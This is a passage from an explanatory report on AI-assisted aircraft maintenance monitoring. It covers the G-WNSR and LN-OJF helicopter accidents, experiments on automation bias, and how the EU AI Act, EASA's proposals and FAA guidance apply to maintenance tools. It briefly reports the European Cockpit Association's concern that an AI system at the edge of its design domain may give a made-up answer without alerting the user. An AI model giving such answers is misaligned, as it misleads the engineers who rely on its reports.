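while the maintenance limit for the accumulated debris was 50. Even perfect plugs would have stayed below that limit. One flake larger than 2 square millimetres would also have been enough to require further action, but technicians found no metal in any of six inspections during the gearbox's last 260 flying hours. The most recent was about 15 hours before the accident. The recorded data does contain a metal warning, but it came just over two seconds after the gearbox began to break up.

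The investigators concluded that neither the maintenance procedures nor the monitoring systems were likely to detect this failure. They found no evidence that the operator's maintenance had contributed to it. Every technician who reported a healthy gearbox had followed the procedure and accurately described what was visible.

### A missed warning and an invisible fault

Someone reading G-WNSR's record today can find the failing bearing within minutes, but LN-OJF's record shows no sign of a gearbox fault. Checking the record after an accident is therefore a practical way to tell whether evidence of the fault was missed or never recorded. The distinction matters because the two problems have almost no remedies in common.

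A clearer screen, a second opinion or a stricter release procedure could have kept G-WNSR on the ground. None of these would have helped LN-OJF, and neither would a lower alert limit, because there was no abnormal trend to detect. More HUMS training would only have made the engineers more confident in a clean result. The investigators suggest that monitoring had this effect across the industry, noting that it led to "increased confidence in existing designs".

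The remedies for a gearbox crack like LN-OJF's are better sensors, physical inspection of parts, or a design that survives the failure. Researchers at Cranfield University have shown that sensors inside a gearbox can improve detection, but their equipment is not yet fit for service. The Accident Investigation Board Norway doubts that an adequate warning system is possible for such cracks, and has recommended that regulators require gearboxes in which no internal failure is catastrophic.

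A monitoring team that studied only vibration data would also have missed the evidence from the gears themselves. Workshops had rejected most of these gears long before the end of their intended life, usually because of dents, corrosion or pitting. As far as the investigators could establish, the manufacturer did not cut open any of the scrapped gears between the 2009 and 2016 accidents to look for cracks below the surface. After the second accident, it examined nearly 500 planet gears and found dents and tiny pits on almost all the second-stage ones.

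For G-WNSR, changing the limit on the existing indicator would not have given more warning than the four flying hours it gave. When the manufacturer looked at other indicators and developed new algorithms, the same recordings gave just over 16 hours. This is encouraging for machine learning, which is good at combining weak signals. But the result comes from one bearing that the developers already knew had failed, so it doesn't show how many false alerts the new algorithms would produce or whether they would catch the next failure.

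### Experiments on relying too much on advice

The engineers on G-WNSR trusted their software too little when it showed something odd and perhaps too much when its main page was green. Experiments have measured excessive trust, often called automation bias, more thoroughly than insufficient trust.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students watch gauges in a simple flight simulation. The students knew the gauges were always right. Half also had a computer aid that pointed out most problems but missed a few. Students with the aid responded correctly to 59 percent of the problems it missed, compared with 97 percent for students who had only the gauges. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

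Experience helps less than one might hope. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified breast images with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. In the main test, 12 of the 40 suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
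| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

Reading medical images is more like aircraft inspection than watching simulated gauges is, and the participants were professionals. But the table compares different images, so it doesn't show how well the same radiologists would have classified each one unaided. An error rate of 30 percent is also far higher than most useful systems would have. People might become suspicious after noticing such frequent errors, or they might be even less watchful with a better system.

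People are also more likely to miss things that are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in pictures that loosely resembled baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. They had no automated advice, so the effect comes purely from expecting to find nothing. A technician who opens engines in which faults are much rarer than 1 percent could easily do worse, although a maintenance task with a set procedure gives more protection than a quick look at a picture.

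These experiments are good evidence that people often fail to correct a computer's mistakes. None of them involved aircraft maintenance, so they are weak evidence of how often a licensed engineer would fail to do so.

### Whether a human signature makes errors safe

Developers often defend an imperfect system by noting that a qualified person makes the final decision. The value of that person depends on whether their errors are independent of the system's. Suppose the system misses 10 percent of faults and an engineer working alone misses 20 percent. If their errors are independent, both miss

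> 0.10 × 0.20 = 2 percent.

But if the engineer sees only the system's output and accepts it in 80 percent of the cases where it is wrong, the combined miss rate is 0.10 × 0.80 = 8 percent, so the engineer's signature lowers the miss rate by only 2 percentage points. For a fault like LN-OJF's, where the engineer has no evidence beyond what the monitoring provides, the signature doesn't lower it at all.

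Adding another person does not always help. Two licensed engineers looked at the same chart for G-WNSR, and the AAIB concluded that their discussion reinforced the mistaken theory of a software glitch. The operator now requires a check by another licensed engineer before release. This check is likely to be more useful if that engineer looks at the data before hearing a colleague's explanation.

Physical evidence is more independent than another opinion about the same data. In June 2022, a routine post-flight check at Norwich found wear on the cover of a tail rotor bearing on a Leonardo AW139 helicopter. The bearing underneath was so badly damaged that, according to the AAIB, the helicopter would probably have lost tail rotor control if it had kept flying. A similar bearing failed on another helicopter type in 2018, causing a fatal accident.

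Engineers also need enough time to act on a warning. G-WNSR's operator downloaded the data at least every five flying hours, much more often than the 25 hours that UK guidance allows, but the bearing gave only about four hours' warning. If such warnings begin at random between five-hourly downloads, one in five bearings will fail before an engineer can see the data. Similarly short warnings had occurred before, with 4.6 and 4.75 hours in two earlier H225 failures.

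The AAIB therefore recommended analysing the data almost in real time and showing any exceedance to the pilots, at least before take-off and after landing. AAIB's *Sikorsky S-92A, G-WNSR*, a record of the responses updated in January 2026, shows that EASA decided not to require this. EASA's rulemaking group considered it unjustified and potentially counterproductive, and EASA pointed out that a false warning in flight could push pilots into a dangerous emergency landing. The AAIB rated EASA's reply "Not Adequate" because the recommendation's minimum was deliberately limited to warnings on the ground. The AAIB has the better argument on that point. After the two earlier H225 failures, the manufacturer had already added a cockpit indication for one vibration indicator. But if nine in ten warnings are false, some helicopters would be stuck on platforms for no reason, and pilots might learn to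 discount the warnings as technicians do.

Better messages could help on the ground. For G-WNSR, one line would have been clearer than the chart:

> Tail rotor gearbox bearing: 17, limit 1.75. Do not release. Call HUMS support.

The manufacturer's newer software comes close to this, with a first page that lists every exceedance. The change is sensible, but the AAIB report doesn't give a figure for how many more warnings engineers catch with it. The software could also block the release while an exceedance is open, so that nobody has to remember to deal with it. Engineers would still need a way to close a false alert by recording the reason and the evidence for it, or the airline would soon find a way to bypass the block.

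Some experimental evidence supports showing how confident a system is at each moment. *Supporting trust calibration and the effective use of decision aids by presenting dynamic system confidence information* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) reports a simulator study of 30 instructor pilots with an aid that used a neural network to diagnose ice on the aircraft. Some pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while others also saw its changing confidence in each diagnosis. The second group had fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse a response that was not working.

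A maintenance screen could do the same with the current probability of a fault. It could also list the faults that the sensors cannot detect next to those that a "no fault found" result covers. On LN-OJF, that list would have included cracks inside the planet gears, so an engineer could at least have known that a gearbox with no alerts was no evidence against them.

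## What regulators require of these systems

Very little binding law deals specifically with AI that advises maintenance staff. The EU's AI Act is in force, but its robustness requirements do not apply directly to a tool that monitors airliner engines. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for aviation and published voluntary technical guidance for developers. The ordinary maintenance rules still apply, so an airline or repair company remains responsible for its work even when software suggested it.

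### Article 15 of the AI Act

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems. Under Article 15, a high-risk system must maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. It must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system itself or its environment. Developers may achieve this resilience through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, and must state the system's accuracy in its instructions.

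A monitor that reported "no fault found" while its temperature data was missing would be hard to reconcile with Article 15 of the EU AI Act, but the article gives no figures. *Standard Setting*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that the Act leaves technical details to the experts who write standards, and that following those standards is voluntary.

The EU postponed the high-risk duties partly because the standards are late. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, Article 15 of the AI Act applies from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I.

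### Does Article 15 cover a ground-based maintenance tool?

The EU's rules for high-risk AI do not appear to cover a tool that monitors airliners from the ground, though trade articles often assume they do. Squire Patton Boggs' *Why are product conformity regimes relevant to high risk AI systems*, a law firm's guide, considers many aerospace AI systems likely to be high-risk because they are used in aircraft that need type certification. iFactory's *EASA AI Trustworthiness Framework for Aviation*, a software vendor's guide, adds that all high-risk aviation AI will need CE marking, the label for products that meet EU safety law, but a ground-based tool does not appear to need it.

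A system is high-risk under Article 6(1) only if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that is covered by a law in Annex I and must be assessed by an independent body. Annex I includes the EU's main aviation regulation, but the current entry, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I*, covers only unmanned aircraft and their engines, propellers, parts and remote-control equipment. That entry does not cover airliner engines or the software that monitors them.

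Article 15 does not apply directly, even to drones, because the aviation regulation is in Section B of Annex I. Article 2(2) of the Act exempts AI in Section B products from nearly all the high-risk duties, including Article 15 and CE marking.

A system can also be classed as high-risk under Annex III. The annex does not list engine monitoring, but it does list some uses of AI to manage workers, and a maintenance planning tool could unintentionally fall into that group.

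| System | Position under the AI Act | Does Article 15 apply directly? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ground-based monitor for airliner engines | Outside both annexes | No |
| Safety monitor in a drone that needs certification | High-risk, Annex I, Section B | No |
| Planner that assigns inspections according to technicians' past behaviour | Probably high-risk, Annex III | Probably, from 2 December 2027 |

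Article 4 also applies to AI that is not high-risk, so an airline must still take measures to support its staff's understanding of the AI they use. The July amendment makes clear that the airline need not guarantee any particular level of understanding. Teaching engineers the difference between "no fault found" and "not assessed" would be a sensible measure.

### How Article 108 may bring the requirements in

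Article 108 works through the aviation regulation. Since 27 July 2026, the European Commission has had to take the high-risk requirements, including those in Article 15, into account when it writes detailed aviation rules on AI systems that are safety components. This duty binds the Commission, not airlines.

DATUREX's *Amendments to Regulation (EU) 2018/1139* reproduces the paragraphs added to Articles 17 and 19 of the aviation regulation, which deal with airworthiness. Article 17 matters most here because the Commission also uses it for maintenance rules. The July law added similar paragraphs to seven more articles, in fields such as flight operations and aerodromes. The phrase "taken into account" leaves the Commission a good deal of freedom. The European Union says the change should not interfere with aviation's existing authorities and approval procedures.

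Article 108 does not repeat Annex I's restriction to drones, so a future rule could cover a maintenance tool for airliners if the tool is a safety component. The July law defines a safety component as one that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Software used only to optimise performance or make a service more efficient does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

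The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include an example very close to maintenance monitoring, an AI system that detects whether safety-related parts are worn and may need replacement. Under the guidelines, a false negative, or missed fault, is a kind of failure, and leaving a product in an unsafe state counts as endangering people, though purely financial loss does not. The draft appeared in May, two months before the new definition became law. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

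Under these definitions, the same software could be a safety component at one airline and not at another. A developer might sell an EGT monitor to help airlines plan workshop visits. If it fails, an engine goes to the workshop too early or too late, which mostly costs money. But if an airline relies on the same calculation to prevent compressor stalls, which was the aim of the FAA's 2010 order on CFM56-5B engines, a missed fault could endanger a flight.

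It is less clear whether software on the ground counts as a "component" of an aircraft. The draft guidelines accept that a remote service can be high-risk, but they also describe a safety component as part of the regulated product. On large airliners, monitoring is so far allowed to replace only scheduled tasks that do not concern safety, so the answer should affect few tools yet.

### EASA's proposal of November 2025

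EASA is meant to set the detailed requirements for aviation. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment, which is a draft rule that is open to public comment and not binding on airlines. EASA presents it as a set of specifications for trustworthy AI that responds to the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA and the training company CAE describe what the proposal would require:

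- Before asking for authorisation, an organisation assesses the risks, including both ordinary system failures and hazards specific to AI.
- It defines the operational domain and shows that the data for training, validation and testing represents it.
- It verifies performance and robustness. EASA names behaviour on data from outside the intended domain as one of the problems that the proposal addresses.
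- In service, it measures performance with indicators of its own, detects deviations and keeps records that investigators can trace.

An airline could meet the last requirement by tracking the share of flights that the system could not assess. But because the airline chooses its own indicators, it could instead track average accuracy over all flights, which would hide poor performance on the few worn engines.

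The proposal also rules out learning during operation in certified settings. Developers may retrain a model only offline and must introduce the new version through a documented change. This would keep a monitor in service from learning to treat a sensor's drift as normal, though a yearly update could still introduce the same mistake. EASA plans to start by limiting how critical a function AI may perform.

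The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, warned against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited authority over operations in safety-critical contexts. It wants humans to remain the "sole decision-making authority", which would change little for maintenance tools that only advise. It also considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can trace how they reach their outputs. This would change a lot for tools that use large neural networks, because engineers can record every input and output but often cannot explain a particular result in terms a technician could check.

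The association also objects that an AI system at the edge of its operational design domain may stop giving answers, or may give a made-up answer without alerting the user. The made-up answer is worse, because an airline can use its fallback task when it can see that a monitor has stopped.

The proposal is generic, which is its largest gap. EASA told Halldale that a second proposal would connect the framework to existing aviation regulations, and Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* gives 2026 as the planned year. EASA's September 2026 overview of its AI work lists the first proposal but not the second. Until the second becomes law, the maintenance rules will not require repair companies or airlines to use the new specifications.

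### EASA's AI levels

In an overview of its approach for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) classifies AI into four levels by how much authority it has. The maintenance examples in the table are illustrative.

| Level | Role of the AI | Maintenance example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Software that compresses old flight recordings for an archive |
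| 1 | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide | An EGT alert that an engineer reviews |
| 2 | Cooperates with a person and takes some decisions or actions under supervision | A system that books inspections itself while a planner watches |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention | A system that releases an aircraft to service on its own |

Level 1 consists of Level 1A, where the AI gives people information to support their work, and Level 1B, where it also helps them make decisions. Nearly all current maintenance tools are Level 1A or 1B.

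If the engineer has no other evidence, a Level 1 tool that wrongly reports a gearbox as healthy can contribute to an accident just as a Level 3 system can. EASA therefore uses safety impact as a criterion separate from level, and warns in its overview that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

### The Concept Paper and its two maintenance cases

EASA's most detailed technical guidance is its Concept Paper on AI. Issue 02, published in March 2024, covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2 and forms the basis of the rulemaking behind NPA 2025-07. EASA describes the paper's objectives as usable but not definitive. It may still refer to them in an individual certification project, so a developer who ignores them could have to address them later.

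The paper applies the guidelines to examples from several parts of aviation, including two from maintenance. The first, at Level 1A, is controlling corrosion by inspecting each aircraft according to its use. For example, an aircraft parked overnight by the sea could be inspected earlier than one based in a dry inland city. In the second, at Level 1B, the AI helps an inspector interpret X-ray, ultrasonic and thermal images to find damage.

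Missing data would affect these two systems differently. Suppose an aircraft changes owners and the records of where it was parked for two years are lost. If the corrosion model ignores those years, it treats them as harmless and sets the inspection too late. A safer system would assume the most corrosive environment the aircraft could have been in, or return to the fixed inspection interval. The imaging system could miss damage in areas that the scan did not cover or showed too faintly. It should report "no damage found" only for the parts clearly visible in the image and mark the rest "not assessed".

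Annex 5 of Issue 02 adapts a general EU checklist for trustworthy AI to aviation. It includes questions on whether the developer has defined and tested fallback plans for errors of any origin, with procedures to trigger them, and whether there is a procedure for results with low confidence. These questions suit a maintenance monitor, and a developer who can't answer them probably has no safe response to a sensor dropout. But a developer can answer yes to both with a weak plan. For example, emailing an engineer when confidence is below 5 percent counts as a procedure, but it won't be triggered if a model that has never seen a fault is 99 percent confident that there is none.

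The current version is Proposed Issue 03, which EASA (2026) released in June for comment until 12 August and still lists as proposed on its document page. It adds Level 3 systems and further techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge. The September overview lists large language models among the emerging technologies that EASA planned to discuss at a conference that month, so developers of maintenance assistants should not expect settled rules soon.

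### When a tool may escape qualification

Aviation organisations sometimes have to qualify a software tool, which means producing evidence that they can rely on its output for a particular purpose. In the September overview, EASA suggests that a tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its outputs. If an organisation relies on an output in a safety-related activity without that verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. EASA states this position in a conference paper, and it is not yet a rule for maintenance organisations.

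When an assistant finds the manual page for a brake repair, the technician can verify the whole output by opening the approved manual, checking that the page is current and applies to the aircraft, and working from the manual instead of the assistant's summary. In that case, the assistant may not need qualification. A list of every service bulletin that affects the brake is much harder to verify, because reading the listed bulletins does not reveal whether any are missing. Full verification would require a separate search, which would take away most of the time saved.

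Over the 10,000 flights in the earlier example, a monitor that replaces an inspection would give about 104 alerts, and technicians could verify each one by inspecting the engine. Nobody would inspect the engines after the other 9,896 flights, because the monitor's purpose is to avoid those inspections. Technicians would therefore verify about 1 percent of its outputs, and the remaining 99 percent would include every missed fault. Under EASA's test, this monitor would need qualification.

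Inspecting 5 percent of the fleet by hand would not be full verification, and having a second engineer look at the same screen would not make verification independent. If an airline still carries out all the old inspections while it runs the monitor, the monitor may not need to be qualified during that period. That exemption would end when the airline drops the first inspection, so it makes sense to collect the qualification evidence during the parallel run.

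### What the FAA and industry standards add

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, is a strategy and sets no requirements for particular systems. It proposes to work within existing aviation safety rules and introduce AI step by step. The FAA mainly distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, whereas EASA classifies systems by their authority. In practice, the two agencies' starting points are similar, since EASA's proposal would also keep models fixed between controlled updates.

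The FAA's 2022 guidance on aircraft health monitoring is more useful to an airline today, although it was not written for machine learning. It calls for procedures for missing data and a way to notify staff. Like other FAA advisory circulars, it describes one acceptable way to comply with the rules, and an airline may propose another.

Helicopter guidance sets a higher standard of evidence. The FAA's AC 29-2C, on certifying larger helicopters, has a section on health and usage monitoring systems. In it, "credit" means permission for monitoring to add to, replace or intervene in normal maintenance. To get credit, an applicant has to validate the whole system, from the sensor on the helicopter to the instruction the mechanic receives. Direct evidence can come from real faults in service or from tests on deliberately damaged parts, and the guidance also provides for a controlled introduction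 to service. An airline developer could use this approach for a machine-learning monitor. It would be expensive, because each type of fault needs its own evidence, but it would show much more about the monitor than an accuracy score on simulated engines.

Conventional software standards fit machine learning poorly. DO-178, the main standard for airborne software, relies on tracing code back to written requirements. An engineer can trace the code that withholds a result after six flights without data, but can't trace an individual weight in a neural network to a requirement. Werner and colleagues consider such standards insufficient for AI because much of a system's behaviour now comes from data.

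The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE set out to fill this gap with a joint standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In Issue 02, EASA still listed it as work in progress. As a process standard, it is meant to describe how to develop and approve AI for aviation products. It would help a developer organise the evidence for a maintenance model but would not specify how long an engine may fly without a valid reading.

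### What the rules leave without a number

A monitor's safety depends on several limits that the engineer designing it has to choose. The documents above mostly call for a justification of each limit rather than a specific value.

| Decision | Closest requirement or guidance | Common figure for airliner maintenance AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Longest gap in the data | FAA: procedures for missing information | None |
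| Confidence below which the system withholds a result | Concept Paper: a procedure for low confidence | None |
| Highest acceptable rate of missed faults | Article 15: an "appropriate" level of accuracy | None |
| Highest acceptable rate of false alarms | NPA 2025-07: indicators chosen by the organisation | None |
| Number of independent faults in a robustness test | AC 29-2C: evidence for each credit | None |

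A single figure may not suit every component or model. A 25-hour gap in data, the UK limit for helicopter vibration monitoring, could be far too long for a failing bearing and needlessly short for an air filter that clogs over a year. A single confidence threshold would also mean little, because two models can both output 95 percent confidence while one is wrong five times as often as the other.

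But leaving the choice entirely open allows very different levels of safety. One airline might let the example engine fly 5 times without a temperature reading and another might let it fly 60 times, and each could describe its limit as a documented, tested fallback plan. With the fast-growing fault described earlier, the second airline's engine could lose its whole margin before anyone had to act.

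Regulators could narrow this range without choosing the number themselves. They could require each developer to state the fastest credible growth rate of every fault the monitor covers, and to derive the longest permitted gap from those rates. The developer would also have to publish the miss rate its tests can support and the number of independent engines behind that figure. Airlines could then compare products on the same terms, and the regulator's inspectors could check the arithmetic.
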